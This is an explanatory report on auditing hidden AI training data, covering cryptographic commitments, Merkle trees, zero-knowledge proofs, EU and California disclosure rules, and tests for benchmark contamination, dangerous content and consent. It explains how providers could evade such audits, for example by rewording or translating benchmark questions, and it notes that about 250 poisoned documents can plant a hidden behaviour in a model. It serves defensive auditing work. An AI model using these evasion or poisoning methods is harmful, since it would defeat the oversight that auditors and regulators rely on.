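# Auditing training data for safety without seeing it

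## What it means to audit data that stay hidden

An audit of training data checks the text, images and other records used to train an AI model. Usually, the person checking the records reads them. In an audit of hidden data, the party that holds the data and trains the model (the provider) keeps the records private, and an outside party (the auditor) wants an answer it has good reason to believe without seeing them. Auditors may want to know whether the data contain dangerous material, works whose owners never agreed to their use, or poisoned records, which attackers plant to teach the model behaviour they have chosen. The tools for these audits come from cryptography, hardware security and statistics.

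Suppose a regulator asks whether a language model's training corpus contains a private benchmark of 500 test questions that a testing body wrote and never published. If it does, the model's score on those questions partly measures memory and is too high. The developer says the corpus does not contain them, but will not let the regulator inspect it.

The developer may have good reasons to keep its training data hidden. One is commercial value. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California in December 2025 over a disclosure law, and Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Another is privacy. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) gives medical data as an example of records that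 a provider often cannot release. A licence may also let a developer train on a newspaper's archive but not pass it on. Some text is itself hazardous, and a developer who collects weapons recipes to teach a filter to recognise them should not share the collection. The testing body also has to keep its 500 questions secret, since they stop being useful once the developer has seen them.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues think it is rarely practical to have a trusted inspector read all the data and report only the result. The inspector would need access to trade secrets, deep knowledge of machine learning and strong security, and often no candidate satisfies both sides. They are arguing for a rival method, but the difficulty is real. Even a suitable inspector could not read everything, because the largest text corpora exceed 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which would take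 about 57,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. The inspector would have to run a program over the files, as a remote auditor would like to do, and would still need to check whether these were the files used to train the model.

### The three links

An audit question becomes checkable once someone writes it as a predicate, meaning a program that takes a dataset and returns an answer. In the benchmark case the predicate could return the number of the 500 questions that occur in the corpus. For that number to tell the regulator anything about the model, three things have to hold:

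1. The data link: the dataset is fixed, so that the provider cannot change it to suit the question.
2. The computation link: the answer really is what the predicate returns on that dataset.
3. The training link: the provider trained the model on that dataset and on nothing else.

Without the data link, the developer can delete the 500 questions from a copy of the corpus and run the predicate on that copy, which gives a count of zero that is correct only for the copy. Without the computation link, the developer can publicly commit to the true corpus, then run a different program, or none, and report zero. Without the training link, the developer can commit to a clean corpus and correctly report zero, but also fine-tune the model (give it a further, smaller round of training) on an undisclosed file that contains all 500 questions.

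Most of the difficulty comes from the words "and on nothing else". They make an exclusion claim, which says that some data played no part in training. Inspecting the declared corpus cannot establish this. Establishing it takes evidence that covers all of training, from a known starting point to the finished model, with no gap where other data could enter. In ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, a provider may start from random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or from a public model that someone has already trained. If the provider starts from a public model, the proof covers only the later training, not the data that model learned from earlier.

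The audit evidence must also describe the same model that customers are using. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that a customer who reaches a model over the internet cannot easily tell which version is answering. They reviewed cryptographic tools for every stage, from collecting data to answering users, and found that most of the work secured a single stage. They knew of no working system that joined the stages into one chain.

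### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

Cryptography has a mature method for establishing the data link that takes little computation. It starts from a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and changing even one comma gives an unrelated output. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same output. For SHA-256, the best general method would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts.

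A commitment is a short published value that fixes a hidden dataset. Balan and colleagues say it must be hiding, meaning that the value reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the provider cannot later show different data that match it. A bare hash is binding, but it hides data poorly when they are easy to guess. If a hospital published the hash of each patient record, anyone who guessed a record's exact wording could confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the hashes. The usual fix is to add a long random number, called a salt, to the record before hashing, so that someone who does not know the salt cannot test guesses.

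One hash over a whole corpus would do as a commitment, but to prove anything about a single record the provider would then have to produce all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. Take a corpus of four records, *r1* to *r4*, with salts *s1* to *s4*, and write *H* for the hash function. The provider computes *c1* = *H*(*s1*, *r1*) and likewise *c2*, *c3* and *c4*, and then combines them upwards:

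```
                R = H(a, b)
               /           \
      a = H(c1, c2)     b = H(c3, c4)
        /      \          /      \
      c1        c2      c3        c4
```

The provider needs to publish only the root *R*. If the auditor later asks for proof that *r3* is in the corpus, the provider hands over *r3*, its salt *s3*, the neighbouring value *c4*, and the value *a* from the other half of the tree. The auditor computes *c3* from the record and its salt, then *b* from *c3* and *c4*, then the root from *a* and *b*, and compares the result with the published *R*. If they match, *r3* was in the tree when the provider published the root. To fake this proof for an absent record, the provider would need two inputs with the same hash. The auditor sees *r3* but learns nothing about the contents of the other three records, because *a* and *c4* don't reveal the data they were computed from.

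Each doubling of the corpus adds only one value to the proof, so the proof for a billion records needs about 30 values, or 960 bytes.

The regulator in the benchmark case, by contrast, wants proof that 500 questions are absent. Opening even a thousand records cannot show that. Someone has to run the predicate over every record under the root and prove that the run was correct. This is the computation link, and it requires far more than 960 bytes.

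The root's publication date also matters. If the provider publishes the root after hearing the question, it may commit to a corpus it has cleaned in response. A root publicly dated before training began rules this out, although the provider can still train on other data.

At best, a commitment proves that the data have not changed since a certain date. It is no evidence that they are complete or honestly labeled. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that, in a copyright case, Meta disclosed nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material, and the judge said that the likelihood of its having used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me". The judge's doubt would have been just as reasonable if Meta had made a flawless cryptographic commitment to those nine issues. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes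 the same limit for programs that fetch data from the web, which can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular site but not that the report is correct.

### Who may lie, and what each party learns

Security researchers begin with a threat model, a statement of who may cheat, who may work together and what each party is allowed to find out. Here the main concern is that the provider could swap the data, run a different program, train on undeclared files or describe a dataset falsely. The cryptographic methods assume only that the provider cannot break the hash function or the proof system, even with all the computing power a company could buy.

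An honest provider can also be wrong about its data. If a supplier has sold it a poisoned file, the provider will commit to the file, train on it and truthfully prove every step. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues list the lack of protection against poisoning as one of ZkAudit's limits.

The auditor can't be fully trusted either, because it may want the data or be careless with them. Ideally it learns only the commitment, the predicate's answer and the fact that the links hold. In practice it may learn a little more; ZkAudit, for example, reveals the model's architecture (the layout of its computations), though not its weights. The answers also reveal information about the data, and cryptography can't prevent this. A truthful answer to "Does the corpus contain this patient's record?" reveals the private fact, and twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one record in a million.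 The parties therefore have to agree on which predicates the auditor may run, and how many.

Information can also leak to the provider. In ZkAudit, the auditor sends the predicate to the provider, who runs it. If the regulator writes the 500 benchmark questions into the predicate, the developer can read them and train its next model on them.

Collusion takes several forms. An auditor colluding with the provider might reveal the questions in advance, so that the provider can clean the data before committing to them, or might falsely report a pass. A proof that anyone can check afterwards, as in ZkAudit, guards against the false report but not the advance warning. If an audit relies on special hardware, everyone has to trust the chip's maker. Some zero-knowledge proofs depend on public parameters that a group generates jointly. ZkAudit can use a set to which more than 75 parties had contributed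 by 2023, and which is secure as long as at least one of them was honest.

Six families of methods try to supply the links under these conditions:

- With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider proves that a statement about the committed data is true, for instance that the predicate returned zero, and reveals nothing else about them.
- With replay, the provider saves copies of the model at intervals during training, and the auditor reruns a sample of the steps in between to see whether the results match.
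- With multi-party computation, the provider and the auditor jointly compute the answer from their private inputs, so that the corpus and the benchmark can both stay secret.
- With secure hardware, the predicate or the training itself runs in an enclave, a part of a processor that its operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter, and the chip signs a statement of which program ran.
- With statistical tests on the finished model, the auditor leaves the corpus alone and looks in the model's behaviour for traces of particular records.
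- With differential privacy, the provider trains in a way that limits how much any one record can change the outcome, and the auditor measures whether the limit holds.

### What the law makes providers disclose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 obliges providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The form of the summary is set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and the level of detail depends on the source:

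| Kind of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| All text together | One of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | Names of those above 3% of the public data of their type; a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether there are any, and of what type (text, image and so on) |
| Other private datasets from third parties | Names if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
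| Data scraped from the web | Crawler names, collection dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by volume |
| Users' data | Whether the provider used any, from which services, and of what type |
| Synthetic data | The AI models that produced them |

Small and medium-sized companies may list fewer domains. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

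The summary is of little use to the regulator with the benchmark. The 500 questions could be on a website outside the top 10%, in a licensed dataset or in users' chat logs, and a truthful summary would not reveal them. The Commission chose this level of detail to protect trade secrets. Its AI Office checks whether the provider has filled in the form correctly, "without performing a work-by-work assessment" and without checking whether particular content went into the model. The notice only recommends that providers answer rightsholders who ask about domains missing from the list.

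The Commission has stronger powers behind this, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. In the European Commission's edition of the Act, *Article 91* lets it demand documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance, with fines for false or incomplete answers. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and *Article 93* lets it have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission could use a demand for information to put the benchmark question to the developer, provided it can tie the question to some duty in the Act. But the answer would be the developer's own statement, and the threat of a fine makes lying more expensive without helping anyone detect it.

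Evaluations might go further. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that the access the Commission requests may include a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The list doesn't mention training data, but it is open-ended, so the Commission could argue that it covers them. A provider could reply that the regulation refers throughout to access to the model.

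California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. The amended text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), lists twelve items that developers must post on their websites, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a general range is enough), the dates of collection, and whether the data include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic material. Systems solely for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are defence systems available only to federal bodies. The statute requires a "high-level summary" and provides no way to check it against the data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works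 and leaves penalties to other laws.

xAI disputes even this much, arguing that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In its appeal, it says that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. Brittain (2026), in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported that a federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The appeals court heard the company on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still post their summaries.

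## Turning dangerous content, benchmark contamination and missing consent into tests

Disclosure laws require providers to describe their data, but an auditor has a specific question about it. Since the auditor may not read the records, they have to use a program to answer that question. Suppose a filter misses one in ten dangerous documents in a public corpus. A cryptographic proof that the same filter found nothing in a hidden corpus would not rule out misses at the same rate. A hidden audit can therefore do no better than the error rates researchers measure on open data.

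Three figures describe these errors. The hit rate, or recall, is the share of bad records that the predicate flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of good records that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged records that are bad, and it depends heavily on how common bad records are.

### Benchmark contamination

Most developers look for runs of words that appear in both the test questions and the training data. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. The predicate lists all the n-grams in the test questions and searches each training document for them. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 in 2020, and 13 is still a common choice.

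The settings differ between developers. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes a training corpus built mainly from permissive sources, converts all text to lower case, drops very common words and ignores exam instructions and other boilerplate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, uses runs of 8 tokens and treats a benchmark item's question, answer and background passage separately, so a page that copies only the question scores lower than one that copies all three. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses stretches of 50 characters and labels a test question clean if under 20% of its stretches occur in the corpus, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious in between.

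The amount of copied benchmark text in open corpora varies widely. *FLUX* (2026) compared about 62 million documents with nine benchmarks and found only 243 that overlapped. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that a dataset for the later training of Olmo 3, an open language model, contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error. Some matches are harmless. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched samples of four corpora for 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, under 0.3% of items matched. The other three matched more often, but the shared text was in the background passages, and the answers had not leaked.

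Rewording defeats this kind of predicate easily. The 15-word sentence "A train leaves the station at nine and travels north at sixty kilometres an hour" contains three 13-word runs, and changing "nine" to "ten" breaks all three. One of its eight 8-word runs survives. Shorter runs catch more reworded text but also more stock phrases.

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how much reworded material gets through. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers had already applied standard methods for removing benchmark text. They were looking for semantic duplicates, meaning training items that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. They reported at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. Then they ran the published decontamination methods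 on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed:

| Method | Share of CodeForces duplicates removed | Share of MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-word overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

They used embeddings to find the duplicates. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Computing embeddings for 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight H100 chips. That text covered all of Olmo 3's later training data but only 1% of its pretraining data, the bulk text a model learns from first. High similarity alone did not reliably identify duplicates. Even among the closest 0.1% of matches, the share of true duplicates ranged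 from almost nothing for the least similar to between 60% and 85% for the most similar.

A language model therefore had to judge the candidate pairs. On 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, it caught at least 96% of the equivalent ones and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. But it judged up to 100 candidates per test question from each dataset, and at a 5.5% error rate it would wrongly flag about five out of 100 non-duplicates. The headline figures of 76% and 100% therefore depend heavily on a second pass, in which a stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds because the judge also missed some duplicates, including 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task was part of the other.

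Semantic duplicates raise benchmark scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded questions from one half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. These models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than models fine-tuned on clean data. They had not seen the questions in that half in any form. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model fine-tuned on clean data got worse during training. The number of duplicates was an estimate based on MBPP, another benchmark, because the Olmo 3 data contained no duplicates of MuSR.

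It is less clear that every semantic duplicate should count as contamination. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate in the corpus was just code that does this, as in many programming tutorials. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of MBPP problems, its score on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, rose from 55% to 67%, so the model had evidently learned something useful beyond MBPP. A predicate strict enough to catch every reworded question would also flag a lot of ordinary teaching material.

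Text matching also misses translated benchmark questions. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) reports that four models all scored higher on the English version of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after training on Arabic versions of benchmark questions. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a corpus translated into 36 languages, avoids the problem by checking the English documents before translating them. An auditor who can query only the finished corpus can't do this.

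If a 13-word predicate returns a count of zero for the regulator's 500 unpublished questions, that is good evidence against careless copying, but almost no evidence against a developer having obtained the questions and used a language model to rewrite them. Tests of the finished model alone may not help either, because those that search for memorised wording are also likely to miss reworded questions.

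### Dangerous content

The usual tests for dangerous content are keyword lists and trained classifiers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe both in unusual detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to know whether removing text on weapons-relevant biology before training would keep a language model ignorant of the subject. As a fairly harmless stand-in, they used the topics of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

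A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on these topics. The researchers kept 6,178 terms, each with at least 40% of its occurrences in such papers rather than in general biology. The strong version of their filter removed any document containing two or more of the terms, which came to 8.42% of about 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents for a shorter final phase of training. In the weak version, a classifier checked the final-phase documents flagged by the term list and restored some of them, reducing the share removed from that phase to 4.96%.

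On a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it flagged about 69% of the harmless documents in the set. On the real pretraining corpus, it flagged only 8.42% of all documents. The rates differ so much because the test set consisted largely of biology papers and of web pages that the list had already flagged. A predicate's false-alarm rate depends on the mix of documents, which an auditor who can't see the corpus doesn't know.

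O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their filters' errors on the real corpora, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work. They did read some samples, and the documents that the classifier had failed to clear included a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopaedia entry on a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

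They infer a high hit rate from what the trained models could not do. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. On a version of WMDP-Bio without the easily guessed questions, the unfiltered model answered 43% correctly, against 35% with the strong filter and 34% with the weak one; guessing gives 25%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the strongly filtered one 24%. Average scores on general knowledge hardly changed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation that training did.

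The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a clean corpus does not guarantee a harmless product. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a less encouraging result on fine-tuning. After medical text was filtered out of the training data of a model with 1 billion parameters, fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers made it as good at predicting such papers as an unfiltered model. The two experiments used models of different sizes and measured different abilities, since predicting the wording of a paper is not the same as answering hard questions about it, but the durability of filtering is still far from settled.

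A high score on a test set may not carry over to real data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared classifiers for detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. A large model given written instructions classified these best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). A small model fine-tuned on labelled examples came second with 0.94. When they used the two in sequence to filter real pretraining data, the model trained on the result scored slightly higher on questions about these weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better. It lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%,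 which removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which gives 25%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic documents were too unlike real ones.

The unit that the predicate examines also matters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), again with medicine as the stand-in, compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. An unfiltered model needed about a thirtieth of the training computation to match the medical ability of the largest document-filtered model, and about one seven-thousandth to match that of the token-filtered model. Harmful passages can appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a count of dangerous documents will either miss those passages or include a lot of harmless text around them.

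Rathi and Radford also point out that their classifier recognises medical knowledge, but the real target is any text that makes a model more capable in medicine. Some of that text may not mention anything medical. No content predicate can identify such text exactly, because what a record teaches depends on the model and on the rest of the training set.

Biological data allows a simpler test because sequence databases label each entry with the organism it comes from. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. A program can check this by looking up the labels. But when the auditor can't see the data, the provider supplies the labels, and a label can be false even if the record looks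 genuine.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of dangerous documents, raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and scans a million documents of which 0.1% are dangerous:

| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

The classifier flags 10,890 documents, or 1.09% of the corpus, and 9,990 of those flags (92%) are false. If 10% of the documents were dangerous, only 9% of its flags would be false. This is why a filter can look precise on a test set where a third of the documents are dangerous and then fail on web text. When only 0.1% of documents are dangerous, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for even half the flags to be correct.

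Developers who filter their own data can tolerate false positives. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) notes that these errors leave them with less training data, but that data are often plentiful. The keyword filter in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which targets text about AI, deliberately favours recall over precision and flags 9.3% of the pretraining corpus. When an auditor reports a false positive, however, the provider is wrongly accused and cannot easily rebut the accusation without showing the document.

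An auditor who knows both error rates exactly can calculate the true share of dangerous documents by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate: (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%. This correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 1.089% instead of 1%, a corpus with no dangerous documents would produce the same count, and nobody knows the false-alarm rate on a hidden corpus to a tenth of a percentage point. An auditor can therefore use a raw count from such a classifier to rule out a corpus full of dangerous material, but not to show that a corpus is free of it.

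### Consent

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give a check for copyrighted content as an example of what ZkAudit could prove. Taken literally, that check would return "yes" for practically any web corpus, because copyright protects even an ordinary blog post as soon as someone writes it. The audit needs to test for permission instead, and a program can do that only by consulting a list.

The list can contain licensed works, in which case every record in the corpus must match an entry, or opted-out works, in which case no record may match one. If the provider strips the formatting from an article or cuts it into pieces, the text no longer matches its entry exactly. An honest provider then fails an audit against a licence list, so it has a reason to keep its records in order. With an opt-out list, however, the altered article passes unnoticed, which gives the provider a reason to keep its records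 messy.

Sharma (2026) built a test of the first kind in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*. A bank might suspect that a financial technology company has trained a model on stolen customer records, but showing those records to prove the theft might break privacy law. In Sharma's protocol, the bank commits to a list of the records it has authorised, and the company proves for each training record whether it is on the list. The check adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record, however long the list is. A billion records would therefore require 20 terabytes and 52 days of computing on a single machine. Sharma tested the protocol on a table of credit-card customers, where records have a fixed form. The protocol relies on two separate commitments to the training data and does not yet enforce that they contain the same data.

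Web text rarely has a fixed form, so a consent predicate for it needs near-duplicate matching. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of word runs two texts share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. A 1,000-word article has 998 overlapping three-word runs. Changing ten scattered words alters 30 of them, which leaves 968 shared runs out of 1,028, a similarity of 0.94. At a typical threshold of 0.8, the predicate catches this copy. It misses a 300-word excerpt, which shares only 298 runs out of 998, a similarity of 0.30. The auditor could instead measure the fraction of the excerpt's runs that occur in the article, which is 100% here, but this would also flag a brief review that consists mostly of quotations.

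Neither measure catches thoroughly rewritten text. When Spiesberger and colleagues combined MinHash, a fast way of estimating Jaccard similarity, with 13-word overlap, they removed 0.09% of their CodeForces duplicates and none of the MBPP ones. Those were programming problems, but a reworded or translated news article poses the same difficulty. Whether the rewritten article still needs the owner's permission is a legal question that can't be settled by measuring similarity.

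Even a perfect match shows only that the text is in the training data, not that the developer had permission to use it. Two companies can hold identical copies of an article, one with a licence and one without. A licence may cover search but not training, or training for research but not for a commercial product, and it may have expired before the training run began. A patient may have agreed to let a hospital use a scan for treatment only. Permission depends on contracts, consent forms and dates, not on the text or image itself, and somebody has to turn these into a list before any program can use them.

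Selecting data by source, as MixtureVitae does, leaves open whether the source had the right to license it. A website may put an open licence on material that a user uploaded without owning it. An opt-out list that identifies works by web address can also miss copies, since the same text may appear at another address.

### How many records to sample

When each check is expensive, because a human expert or a very large model has to make it, the auditor may examine a random sample instead of the whole corpus. If a share *p* of the records is bad, the chance that *n* random draws all miss is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record, this has to be 5% or less, which gives:

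```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)    or roughly 3/p when p is small
```

If 1% of the records are bad, a random sample of 299 has at least a 95% chance of including one. If the person or program checking them recognises only 90% of bad records, the effective share drops to 0.9% and the required sample rises to 332. Neither figure depends on the size of the corpus.

Rare records are much harder to find. The FLUX corpus had 243 contaminated documents in 62 million, and at that rate the auditor would need about 760,000 samples to find one. If 250 documents in a billion are bad, the auditor would need about 12 million. The figure of 250 is realistic, because researchers have found that roughly that many poisoned documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a language model. No team of experts will read 12 million documents. A program can quickly scan that many for keywords, but then it might as well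 scan the whole billion.

Often the auditor wants to estimate how common bad records are, and not merely to find one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives a sample size that works whatever the true share is. With *m* random samples, the chance that the true share exceeds the observed share by *e* or more is at most exp(−2*me*²). Setting this equal to the failure probability *d* that the auditor will accept, and solving for *m*, gives:

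```
m = ln(1/d) / (2e²)
```

For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, *e* is 0.01 and *d* is 0.05, so *m* is 2.9957 / 0.0002, or 14,979 after rounding up. An auditor who finds that 0.3% of these samples are bad can be 95% confident that the true share is below 1.3%. Halving the permitted error quadruples the sample size to 59,915, and an error of 0.1 percentage points requires about 1.5 million samples.

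One percentage point of a billion documents is 10 million, so this bound is of little use against rare dangers. If all 14,979 samples are clean, the first formula gives a tighter limit of about 0.02%, which still allows for about 200,000 bad documents.

Both calculations assume the provider cannot predict which records the auditor will draw, so the random choice must come after the commitment and from a source the provider doesn't control.

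### Who chooses the predicate, and can it be public?

The provider's existing filter is the most convenient predicate, but it is nearly useless for an audit. If the provider has already removed every document that scores above a classifier's threshold, the corpus will pass that classifier at that threshold, however many dangerous documents the classifier misses. The auditor therefore needs a predicate whose errors differ from those of the provider's filter.

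Auditors can't easily learn what the providers' filters do, either. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering their pretraining data, but none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, by what method, or how well the filtering worked. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said of the companies, "They are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything."

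A filter's result can depend on a cut-off that someone has to choose. The *Deep Ignorance* classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1. The two-stage filter removed 4.96% of the final-phase documents when the cut-off was 0.0105, but only 2.02% when it was 0.5. A proof that the corpus "passed" therefore means little to anyone who doesn't know the cut-off.

The choice is also political. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the filters that remove dangerous knowledge can also remove historical events or viewpoints that a government dislikes. This risk is a strong reason to publish predicates. A regulator with the power to set a secret predicate could demand proof that a corpus contains no mention of a massacre, and the public would see only that the model had passed a safety audit.

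There are also reasons to keep the tests secret. A provider that has the classifier can reword a document until it passes. A detailed list of dangerous terms may help someone looking for dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's summary of a project it led, says the researchers could be fairly open because their target was only a proxy. Even so, they did not release the documents they had filtered out. Test questions and lists of patients also have to stay secret. Publishing hashes of a benchmark's n-grams does little to hide the questions, because neighbouring n-grams share all but one word, so anyone who recognises one can guess the next. Matching two sets while keeping both properly hidden requires multi-party computation.

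To keep the provider from cleaning the data to suit the test, the auditor can publish a commitment to the predicate, wait for the provider to commit to the corpus, and only then reveal the predicate. Everyone can then see what the test was. This works for a classifier or a threshold, but not for material that must never become public. It also fits badly with proposals for developers to prove during training that their data satisfy a content filter, because they would have to know the filter while the run was still under way. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, is one such proposal. The auditor also needs a new predicate for each audit, because the previous one is already public.

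## Zero-knowledge proofs about a committed dataset

A zero-knowledge proof can give the auditor a reason to believe the provider's answer. After the auditor has chosen a predicate and the provider has committed to its data, the provider runs the predicate on its own machines. It then publishes the answer with the proof, a short piece of data that anyone can check without seeing any of the records.

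Suppose the predicate is a classifier for weapons text, and the provider reports that it flags none of the records under the root *R*. Cryptographers divide such a claim into a public part and a private part. The public part, called the statement, consists of *R*, the classifier with its threshold, and the answer zero. The private part, called the witness, consists of the records and their salts. The provider proves that it knows a witness for which two things hold:

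1. Hashing the records with their salts and combining the results up the tree gives *R*.
2. Running the classifier on those same records flags none of them.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) names three properties that proof systems for auditing need. Completeness means an honest provider always convinces the checker. Soundness means a provider making a false claim has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker. Zero knowledge means the checker learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true.

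These proofs require knowledge soundness, a strong form of soundness under which the provider must actually possess the witness. There are far more possible datasets than the 2<sup>256</sup> possible roots, so some harmless dataset almost certainly hashes to *R*, even if the provider's real corpus is full of weapons recipes. A proof that such a dataset exists would therefore be worthless. But nobody can find one, so a provider that knows a harmless dataset under *R* must have committed to that dataset.

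To show that a proof system is zero-knowledge, cryptographers describe a program, called a simulator, that produces convincing fake proofs without the witness. It can do this because it has a power no real provider has, such as choosing the checker's random questions in advance. If nobody can tell the fake proofs from real ones, the real ones can't reveal anything about the data.

### From a program to arithmetic

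Before proving anything, the provider has to rewrite the predicate as equations between whole numbers. The arithmetic is modular, so numbers wrap around at a large prime, as hours do at twelve. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues lay the numbers out in a grid and constrain its cells. Each constraint requires either that two cells are equal, that some cells in a row match an entry in a fixed table, or that a polynomial in a row's cells equals zero.

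Finding the larger of two numbers shows how this works. A copyright predicate might need it to keep the highest similarity score between a training image and a set of protected ones. Modular arithmetic has no "greater than", so the provider fills in the maximum *c* of *a* and *b* itself, and the constraints check it:

```
(c - a) × (c - b) = 0
c - a is in the table 0, 1, ..., 2^N - 1
c - b is in the table 0, 1, ..., 2^N - 1
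```

The first line forces *c* to equal *a* or *b*, and the other two ensure it is at least as large as both. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 7, then *c* = 7 passes. A provider that wants to hide the high score could enter *c* = 3, which satisfies the first line. But *c* − *b* is then −4, which wraps around to the prime minus 4, an enormous number that is not in the table.

If the programmer forgets the last line, the false maximum passes and the proof is still valid. Someone therefore has to check the constraints as carefully as the cryptography. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues make a small slip of this kind in describing whole-number division. To show that *a* divided by *c* is *b* with remainder *r*, they require *a* = *bc* + *r* and *c* − *r* ≥ 0. The second constraint allows the remainder to equal *c*, when it should be strictly smaller. As printed, the constraints accept 10 divided by 5 as 1 with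 remainder 5, as well as 2 with remainder 0.

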